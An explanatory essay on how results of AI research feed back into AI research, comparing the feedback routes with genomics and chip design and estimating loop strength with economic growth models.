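# How the results of AI research feed back into the capacity to do AI research

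## Five routes from AI research back to AI research

Some results of AI research are used directly in further AI research. A company that trains a more capable language model gives it to its own engineers, who use it to write code for the next one. A team that finds a cheaper way to train models can run more experiments on the same budget. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on the automation of AI research, gives the older example of automatic differentiation, software that computes the derivatives a neural network needs in order to learn. Researchers once derived these by hand for each new family of models. After Theano and later programs automated this step, far more people could build neural networks. More recently, AI models have become able to do part of the research themselves.

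The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design even better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

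The word "unquestionably" now looks too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of an input that intelligence cannot replace.

The process is now usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people mean very different things by the phrase. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, have sorted the main uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic (June 2026), is stricter still. It reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full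 autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the phrase for Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research.

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean more than one thing. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects definitions from Good onwards and finds two in the writing of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic: a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found similar ambiguity in the technical literature, where labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover quite different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

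Recursive self-improvement has been going on for decades if the term is defined most loosely, but under the strictest definition it has not begun, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It is easier to make progress by asking which results of AI research feed back into further research, and what they change.

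### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Work on one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's structure, a new source of text, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Someone turns an idea into code, and the team tries it on small models, which take little compute to train. They compare each model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the change. Ideas that pass go on to larger trials, because a gain on a small model can vanish on a big one.

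The company commits to the final training run only after this. Over weeks or months, training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts text and then so that it gives useful answers and completes tasks. Finally, the team evaluates the finished model, looks for weaknesses and uses the results in the next round of ideas.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI already plays some part in every stage. Models can write and debug code, generate datasets and pick out patterns across runs. In one early experiment, models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There is less evidence on whether models help to monitor large training runs, which requires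 rules of thumb and quick intervention.

AI research uses five inputs: people, AI workers, experiment compute, training compute and data. AI workers are models that write code or do research, and they run on inference compute, the computing power needed to operate trained models. Experiment compute is the computing power for testing ideas, and training compute is for the final training run. Data includes the text and other material that models learn from, and the tasks they practise on.

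Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of similar proportions at Chinese companies. Epoch AI also thinks it likely that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but more in total, counting experiments.

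The figures for the other inputs are poorer. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. They found no public figure for what companies spend on AI workers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could still be small if it started from a very small base, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that it is still small.

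### The routes and what they change first

A route here is a way that a result of AI research changes the people, models, compute, data or code that later AI research uses. Five routes matter most.

One route is better infrastructure code, the software that keeps thousands of chips working together on experiments and training runs. It includes kernels, the small, heavily used programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave its model Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected this to take two to three days. The repair returned idle chips to useful work. This route affects experiment compute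 and training compute first.

More efficient inference lets a company run more AI workers on the hardware it already owns. If each worker needs half as many chips, the company can run twice as many workers. One way to speed up inference is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next several words and a large model checks the draft in a single pass, keeping only what agrees with its own predictions. The text is as good as what the large model would have produced alone, but takes less time to generate.

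Better training data often comes from models themselves. Chan and colleagues note the growing importance of such synthetic data and cite 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. They then used the rewritten answers to train a later model. Data is the first input to change, and nothing else changes until someone trains a model on it.

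More efficient algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of progress, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They add that a fuller account would look at abilities beyond text prediction and at whether the gains are the same for small and large models. More efficient algorithms first make training compute go further. Where the same methods work on small models, experiment compute goes further too.

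The remaining route is the one Good had in mind, a more capable model that does research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. This was some way short of an independent research programme, because people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size. But the experiment does show that this route first changes the ability of AI workers rather than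 their number.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides the subject differently, into three feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. The five routes here all fall within or close to its software loop, which includes training algorithms, synthetic data and better use of compute at run time. Better models also support research less directly, by earning revenue that pays for chips and data, but successful firms in most industries have a similar loop.

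### Quality or speed

The five routes help research in different ways, so adding them up does not fully describe their effect.

Experiment throughput is the number of experiments of a given size that a team completes in a given time. Researcher quality is how much the team learns per experiment, which depends on how well its researchers, human or model, choose, design and interpret experiments. The pace of learning is the product of the two. If a team runs 100 experiments a month and 5 of them teach it something useful, faster code that doubles throughput would give it 200 experiments and 10 useful results. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well would also get 10 useful results, from the original 100 experiments and the same chips.

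For that month the two improvements are worth the same. Later their value can differ, because some kinds of speed are close to a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. A better researcher may also work out what to speed up next, which a faster kernel can't do.

The test for any result that feeds back into research is whether it changes which experiments researchers choose and how they interpret them, or only how many experiments they run and what those experiments cost.

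When experiments take less money or work, researchers also choose different ones. Automatic differentiation, for example, let them try networks whose derivatives nobody would have worked out by hand. To be fair, the test must therefore compare researchers' decisions with and without the improvement when they have the same candidate experiments, requiring the same money and work, and later see the same results. If their choices and conclusions don't differ, the improvement was in throughput, even if it also made new experiments practical.

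The test also doesn't depend on who produced the result. Claude found the debugging flag, which took some skill, but Anthropic's researchers got back a working cluster, which doesn't help them judge which experiment is worth running.

Anthropic similarly divides its own work into engineering and research. It defines engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in the judgement needed to choose goals, which people in the field call research taste.

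### The comparison with natural science

It matters which side of the line a route falls on because feedback by itself is ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues remark that arguably most technologies feed back into their own development, and the natural sciences have always built instruments that helped them build better ones. If AI research only makes its experiments faster and cheaper, it is doing what other successful sciences do, perhaps at a higher rate.

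Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. This speeds up biology a good deal, because measuring a structure in the laboratory is slow, but the resulting discoveries in biology mostly do not improve the model. For example, using a predicted structure to work out how a parasite's enzyme functions does not teach a biologist how to build a better predictor. Newly measured structures, however, can serve as training data for a later version.

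A finding about how to train AI models can be used to build the next model, which can then help find the next improvement. This section examines the claim that AI research differs from natural science only in the routes that raise researcher quality. On this view, faster code and cheaper runs help AI researchers as microscopes help biologists. A model that picks better experiments than its predecessor has no counterpart in biology, where the tools do not take over the biologist's job.

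The table gives a provisional classification.

| Route | Input it changes first | Quality or speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better infrastructure code | Experiment compute and training compute | Mainly speed |
| Cheaper inference | Number of AI workers | Mainly quantity of AI workers |
| Better training data | Data | Quality, but only once built into a model that does research |
| More efficient algorithms | Training compute needed for a given ability | Quality, but only once built into a model that does research; cheaper experiments before that |
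| More capable models that do research | Ability of AI workers | Quality, directly |

Several of these entries are approximate. Cheaper inference lets a company run more copies of the same worker, but the company can also use the savings to let one worker reason for longer, or to make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can each improve a decision, which is why the entry includes the word "mainly".

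Data and algorithms can improve researcher quality in two steps: they improve a model, and the model then does better research. The second step may fail. For example, a better dataset of programming exercises could produce a model that codes faster but chooses experiments no better than before. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI systems could quickly get better at optimising whatever a benchmark measures but remain weak at what the researchers loosely call "vision" or "taste". A researcher model that only carries out experiments that other people designed adds throughput rather than researcher quality, so it would not belong in the last row.

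A more basic objection is that the distinction may matter less than it appears to. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the number and speed of experiments largely determine the pace of progress, and AI could accelerate its own development considerably without ever acquiring good research taste. Anthropic sells language models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The argument is also consistent with the claim about natural science, which concerns the kind of feedback rather than its strength, since a route of a familiar kind could still be very strong.

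## Lessons from natural science and chip design, where results improve the tools

Scientists have long used some of their results to build better instruments, and the records of genomics and chip design show how this affected the pace of research. The cost of reading DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of computing, yet drug research, which uses genomics heavily, has become far more expensive. Chip designers have used each generation of computers to design the next, but the work has required more and more engineers.

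### Cheap DNA sequencing and expensive drugs

To sequence a genome, a laboratory breaks up the DNA, works out the order of the chemical letters in each fragment and uses a computer to fit the fragments together. The first draft of the human genome took 15 months, ending in June 2000, and cost about $300 million worldwide, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

The institute has tracked costs at the centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, put the cost of a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007. That decline was somewhat faster than Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. The centres then switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and by October 2011 a genome cost about $7,700. The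 cost had fallen more than 900-fold in four years, compared with the fourfold drop that Moore's law would have given. By May 2022 it was a little over $500.

An earlier scientific result, the first human genome, made part of this fall in cost possible. The new machines read short fragments of DNA, and NHGRI based its figures from 2008 onwards on the assumption that a laboratory can line up the fragments against an existing human genome. Without that reference, the laboratory would have to read each stretch of DNA more times.

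NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, but centres that once counted their output in thousands of letters were producing trillions in a quarter by 2017. The cost figures cover labour, machines, chemicals and initial data processing, but not the later work of assembling the sequence, finding where it differs from other people's and interpreting the differences.

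Drug research, by contrast, became less productive per dollar. In 2012 J. W. Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelt backwards. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year while spending grew.

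These two trends can't establish that faster experiments are no help. The sequencing data begin in 2001, so they overlap with the fall in drug productivity for only nine years. Drugs take many years to develop, so the collapse in sequencing costs after 2007 came too late to have much effect on approvals by 2010. And nobody knows what a new drug would have cost without cheap sequencing.

Drug research also became harder for commercial reasons. When a drug's patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper but works as well as before. Over 90% of US prescriptions are now for these generic drugs. A new drug has to improve on them to be worth selling, which pushes companies towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had little success.

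Scannell's comparison does support the narrower conclusion that several steps in a research process can become orders of magnitude cheaper while the whole process becomes more expensive. Sequencing was one of many tools that improved between 1950 and 2010, along with x-ray crystallography, computational chemistry and high-throughput screening, which tests very large numbers of compounds quickly.

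Part of the explanation is the quality of the tests that companies run on animals, on cells or in computer models before they give a drug to people. A test has high "predictive validity" if it ranks candidates in the order that trials in patients would. Scannell argues that predictive validity generally matters more than the ability to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

Suppose, for example, that 10 of 10,000 drug candidates would work in patients, and that a laboratory test passes half of the good candidates and a tenth of the bad ones. About 1,000 candidates go on to human trials, and 5 of them work, or one in 200. Testing ten times as many candidates would find 50 good ones, but about 10,000 would pass, so each expensive human trial would still have a one in 200 chance of success. A better test that passed only a hundredth of the bad candidates, and still half of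 the good ones, would improve those odds to about one in 21.

Success in drug research can also slow later research by making it harder. Companies found good drugs for bacterial infections and high blood pressure using animal tests that predicted human results well. Once those drugs became cheap generics, finding more of them was much less profitable, and the tests lost most of their commercial value. Most of the remaining diseases lack a test that predicts human results well.

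Since about 2010, annual drug approvals have roughly doubled, and output per dollar has recovered a little. Scannell attributes this to modern genetic methods, which help researchers match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it. This works best for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, where researchers can find or build tests that predict well. As a result, each new drug has fewer eligible patients.

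Cheaper sequencing presumably contributed to this recovery. If so, it helped researchers choose better experiments as well as run them faster, which is evidence against the view that the tools of natural science only add throughput. With a better disease model, scientists learn more from each experiment, even if they are no better at science than before.

### AlphaFold and the steps that set the pace

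A laboratory can spend months or years measuring a difficult protein structure, whereas AlphaFold usually predicts one within hours. A chemist who wants a molecule that fits a particular protein can start from the prediction, but it does not show whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

Much drug research moves only as fast as researchers can answer that second question. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop and the team spends one of them on the protein's structure. An instant prediction would shorten the project to eleven years. It might also let teams start projects that they would otherwise have avoided because the structure was too hard to measure. Either way, the team must still find out whether the drug works in people.

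In 2023, Scannell expected AI to have a modest effect on the drug industry's near-term productivity, because the areas where AI had progressed most were rarely the ones that limited drug research. He accepted that progress on protein folding was real, but pointed out that molecular biologists and computer scientists had worked together on such problems for decades while the number of drugs per research dollar collapsed.

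He gives the example of cancer drugs, which have among the highest failure rates of any major field. Around 1,500 compounds were in human trials in 2018. Companies had chosen them using laboratory and animal models that, in his account, nearly everyone involved believes to be inadequate. Developing more compounds, or better-fitting ones, would not fix the models. Companies can get strong patents on new compounds, but they have little reason to pay for better models, because competitors can use what they learn from a new model without helping to fund it.

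AI may have succeeded with protein structures first because suitable data already existed. AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of structures that biologists had measured over decades, and these closely resembled the ones it had to predict. Scannell notes that pattern-recognition methods perform poorly without such training data. For many diseases that still lack good treatments, the data come from the same laboratory models that have failed to identify useful drugs.

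In the three years since his forecast, language models have become able to plan experiments and analyse their results, so they may help with more of the process than AlphaFold does. They might also help design better disease models, which would address the main constraint directly. Testing whether a treatment slows a disease that develops over years would still take time.

AI research has a similar problem with its tests, since gains on small models can vanish on large ones. In this way a small model is like an animal model of a disease, and running ten times as many small trials is of limited use if they predict the large run badly. AI researchers have an advantage because they can check a prediction by training a larger model, which is expensive but takes weeks or months and puts no patients at risk.

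### Computers that design computers

Chip design is a closer parallel to AI research than biology is, because its product is also one of its main tools. No engineer could place and connect billions of transistors by hand, so software does much of this work, and that software runs on earlier chips. Some companies now also use AI to design parts of chips. If feedback from results to tools were enough to make research easier over time, one would expect chip design to have become easier.

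In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied how much research it took to keep chips improving. They treated a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not be counted as more research.

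Bloom and colleagues use the version of Moore's law in which the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They find that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the rate of doubling stayed fairly steady, the average researcher has, by this measure, become less than an eighteenth as productive.

Bloom and colleagues report rising research effort and falling research productivity across the industries, products and firms they examined, not just in chips. The blog Nintil, which discusses their approach critically, cites a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States.

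The figure of 18 already includes the help that engineers got from better computers. If better design software had made each engineer ten times as effective over the period, the difficulty of the next doubling would have had to rise about 180-fold for productivity to fall to an eighteenth. Feedback through design tools could therefore have been strong, but still weaker than the growth in difficulty. Without those tools, the industry would have needed even more people or progressed more slowly.

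Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an earlier version of the study objects to treating a constant percentage growth rate as normal. After 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips were about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as much density as all the previous ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first. Measured by absolute density added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive. On this view, it is odd to describe ideas as "harder" to find because maintaining a constant percentage rate takes more researchers.

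The objection is a fair criticism of the word "harder". But the growth rate matters for whether progress can speed up by itself, and in chip design that rate held up only because companies kept adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

The extra researchers in chip design were people, who had to be educated, hired and paid. Computers took over circuit layout, while people continued to decide what to build and what to try next. AI that could also make those decisions would itself provide some of the additional researchers. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research staff 18-fold. A company with enough chips could increase its number of AI workers by the same factor much sooner, though they would help only to the extent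 that they could do the work.

### Hanson's toolmakers and Yudkowsky's self-improving mind

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI would follow the pattern of earlier tools. Their posts later became a book, which opens with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?" from 12 November 2008.

Hanson starts with companies that use tools to make other tools. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form a cycle, as when machine tools help to make better measuring instruments, which help to make better machine tools. A set of tools improves especially quickly when the cycle is short and each step strongly helps the next. But Hanson adds that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly.

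He then imagines a firm called UberTool. In a follow-up post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes its plan as pushing a set of tools through a rapid burst of mutual improvement until the firm could basically "take over the world". He asks when such a plan could be reasonable. In this framing, AI is one more set of tools that help improve each other, and the firm's backers have to explain why this burst should last when others did not.

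Yudkowsky thought that past cycles of tool improvement were a poor guide to what would happen with a mind able to rewrite itself, because people had improved their tools for thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same. If an AI could redesign the way it thinks, the redesigned AI would be better at finding the next redesign.

The history of chips supports Hanson's view of tools. Chips and the tools used to design them directly and strongly improved each other for half a century, yet the industry kept needing more researchers. But this history can't settle Yudkowsky's point, because the engineers were human throughout.

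Today's AI research does not match either picture well. Each improvement to a language model has to wait until a company trains a new one, and people still decide much of what goes into it, so the process looks more like Hanson's firm than like a mind that rewrites itself. But the new model can do some of the researchers' work, which no machine tool could do. AI companies also differ from UberTool in selling their tools while they use them, so they don't have to finance the whole burst before they earn anything.

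The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of a researcher's job the models do. If they write code and run experiments while people make all the important choices, AI research resembles chip design. Yudkowsky's argument applies only if better models also make better choices about research and the resulting improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems, a situation that would be new, as he correctly said.

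### Human scientists have improved too

Yudkowsky's contrast depends on human researchers staying much the same, but writing and schools have improved the researchers as well as their tools, even if the brain hasn't changed. Writing let scholars compare more evidence than anyone could remember, and schools teach students in a few years what earlier scholars took centuries to work out.

Statistics is perhaps the clearest case of improved researcher quality, because it changes both the conclusions researchers draw and the experiments they choose. Two researchers who look at the same crop trial can reach different conclusions if only one knows how much yields vary by chance. The one who understands statistics will also plan the next trial differently, for instance by assigning treatments to plots at random.

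Research also produced much of this knowledge. Ronald Fisher worked out many of the standard methods of experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s, while he was at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Problems in agricultural science led to these methods, which then made agricultural scientists better at their work. Natural science can therefore improve how scientists design experiments, as well as making experiments faster or cheaper.

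AI could still differ in how quickly and how often the improvement happens. A statistical method spreads as people learn it, and every new generation of scientists has to learn it again. Once a company has trained a better model, it can run many copies at once, each starting with the same abilities, and then do the same with the next model. These practical differences are large, but they concern the length and strength of the cycle, which is how Hanson framed the question.

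The contrast also looks weaker because a general AI model can help researchers outside AI. If it can suggest a better control for an experiment or detect a mistake in an analysis, it can make both biologists and AI engineers better at research. Researchers in every science might then improve at about the same time, and a test of researcher quality alone would not distinguish AI research from other fields.

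As with AlphaFold, a biologist's discoveries rarely help anyone build the next general model, so the biologist has to wait for AI researchers to produce it. AI researchers can use their own discoveries to build that model, which may then be more helpful to both fields.

Research in other fields can also help people build AI. A mathematician may find a faster algorithm that AI companies can use, and a physicist may find a better material for chips. But most results in these fields never reach the people who build general AI models, whereas a large part of AI research is about building them.

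## Growth models: when a feedback loop sustains itself

Advances in chip design helped produce further advances for half a century, but the work still needed more people every decade. AI research could follow the same pattern, or it could speed up by itself. That depends on how much each improvement helps later research and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Economists compare these effects using growth models, which are equations that describe how inputs such as labour and past discoveries produce new discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues build theirs in steps from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the study of chip researchers.

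### The Jones model

Applied to AI, the Jones model describes how researchers add to algorithmic efficiency, A. The improvement they make each year, "new A" for short, depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on A itself:

new A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ determines how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A combines two effects of past progress. Earlier ideas give researchers something to build on, but researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first. The larger β is, the faster improvements get harder to find.

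Both exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If λ is 0.5, for example, 1% more labour produces about 0.5% more improvement a year.

Suppose the elasticity of new A to A is 0.6, and A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. The researchers then add about 1.5 times as much each year as before, but to a stock twice as large, so the growth rate of A falls by about a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.2, they would add 2.3 times as much, and the growth rate would rise by 15%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the growth rate would stay the same. Self-sustaining acceleration is growth that speeds up while labour and all other outside inputs stay fixed, and in the Jones model it requires an elasticity above 1.

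In chip design, transistor density doubled about 25 times at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If twice as many researchers make twice as much improvement, those figures imply an elasticity of about 0.83. That is close to 1, but over 25 doublings the shortfall was enough that keeping growth steady required 18 times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms that also conclude that past ideas alone do not make progress speed up.

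### Adding models that do research

People do all the research in Jones's equation. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, C, which depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T. Efficiency still affects its own growth directly, but now it also raises capability, which helps to improve efficiency further. They call this indirect path the core feedback loop.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises new A by 0.2%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Separate loops add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

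(A → new A) + (A → C) × (C → new A) > 1

where each bracket stands for an elasticity. With a direct elasticity of 0.5 and a core loop of 0.4, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless someone adds staff or chips. If models became somewhat more useful in research, so that the last elasticity rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

Full automation of research is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the loop to sustain itself. The total could pass 1 while people still did much of the work, and it could stay below 1 with no human researchers left if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough.

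A fuller version of the model adds three inputs. Experiment compute, E, and inference compute, K, help produce new A, and data, D, helps produce capability. With these additions, the model covers all five routes.

| Route | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|
| Better infrastructure code | Makes experiment compute (E → new A) and training compute (T → C) go further |
| Cheaper inference | Makes inference compute go further (K → new A) |
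| Better training data | Adds to data (D → C) |
| More efficient algorithms | Raise capability (A → C) and affect how hard the next improvement is (A → new A) |
| More capable models that do research | Produce improvements (C → new A) |

A route is part of a feedback loop only if its arrows lead back to its starting point. Data is an outside input in this version, so a better dataset raises capability once. Data becomes part of a loop when the better model helps produce the next dataset.

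Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a second stock that research can increase. Better models find more efficient ways to run models, the company runs more AI workers on the same chips, and those workers find more improvements of both kinds. This adds to the core loop and could push the total past 1 when the core loop falls short. They think the loop is weak at present, because in a METR experiment AI agents found easy ways to speed up the training of a small model but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

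The other inputs can also limit how much capability contributes to new A. If every idea needs a test of a certain size, a team with the same number of chips gains little from having ten times as many ideas. A shortage of human judgement would have a similar effect if models could do everything except choose the direction of research. Economists call such inputs complements. The more strongly two inputs complement each other, the faster the benefit of increasing only one declines. Elasticities therefore change as the mix of inputs changes, so a loop that passes the threshold this year can fall below it later.

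Researchers disagree about whether data will become this kind of bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. They also cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have. Better algorithms relieve the shortage if the study is right. But if Millidge is right, much of the apparent growth in A came from people collecting and filtering data, and the loop will depend on whether models can take over that work.

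### Putting numbers on the loop

Nobody has measured every arrow, so Cunningham and colleagues simplify. They combine people, AI workers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort, and assume that all research effort produces improvements in the same way. After some rearranging, the condition becomes

return to research × (C → research effort) × (A → C) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio already accounts for improvements getting harder to find, so the direct loop no longer appears separately. From here on, loop strength means this whole product, and the threshold is still 1.

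One analysis puts the return to AI research at about 1. On the estimate it uses, efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did both the staff of the leading companies and the supply of AI chips. Chip design had a much higher return of about six, since density doubled 25 times while research staff doubled about four times. Chip design still did not accelerate by itself, because denser chips did not produce more chip designers.

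They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. A percentage change in an ECI score has no clear meaning, so they treat each point as an equal proportional step in capability. The choice of scale does not affect the final result.

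The remaining number is how much research effort one ECI point adds. With a return of 1 and a capability gain of 6.5, the loop sustains itself only if each point adds more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

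They have almost no direct evidence on this number, so they estimate it from the past two years. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, which is below the threshold.

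A loop of that strength would more than double the growth that staff and chips could produce without it, although growth would still depend on adding them. If outside research inputs keep growing at a steady rate, 1% of extra efficiency leads to 0.56% more, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%.

The result depends heavily on weak inputs. The table puts other plausible values into the same formula, one at a time.

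| Change to the calculation | Research effort added per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 4% | 0.28 |
| Uplift applies only to people's work, taken as a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 1.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that faster staff do not speed up all of research, since labour is only part of it. Each correction lowers the loop strength, and together they would bring it to about 0.1. The calculation is also mismatched, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

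The tenfold figure, from a 2026 estimate that counts gains from every stage of development, would instead put the loop over the threshold. But it fits badly with the other numbers. Tenfold efficiency growth alone would add about 15 ECI points a year, and training compute would add another nine or ten if it kept growing four- to fivefold a year. Claude gained only 16 points in more than a year. Either efficiency has grown more slowly, or compute has, or a given gain in efficiency raises ECI less than the same gain in compute. The threefold figure is more consistent with the rest of the calculation.

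As a separate check based on spending, Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating the AI workforce as the number of workers multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 35% more workers. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on AI workers shows how much such a gain matters to its research as a whole. Even at the top of that range, AI workers would have to account for about half of all research spending for the loop to reach the threshold. Their actual share is unknown but probably small, so this method also gives a loop strength well below 1.

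The 9% is an average, and the current value is probably higher. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised output by only a fifth and the next eight more than tripled it. The average would still be 9%, but each of the later points would have added about 15%, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, models that could do almost no research. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference also suggests that its researchers found the newer models much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

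The assumption that efficiency and compute are interchangeable also may not hold. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only while compute kept growing, and a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop improving however good its AI researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical record can't show how well that search would go, because the supply has never stopped growing for long enough.

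### Narrow skills and growth spurts

This section has so far treated capability as a single quantity, but the loop depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capability and separate them from "broad" capability, which produces value in the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capability enters the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. A model could therefore keep getting better at making training runs cheaper while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm grew no faster than before.

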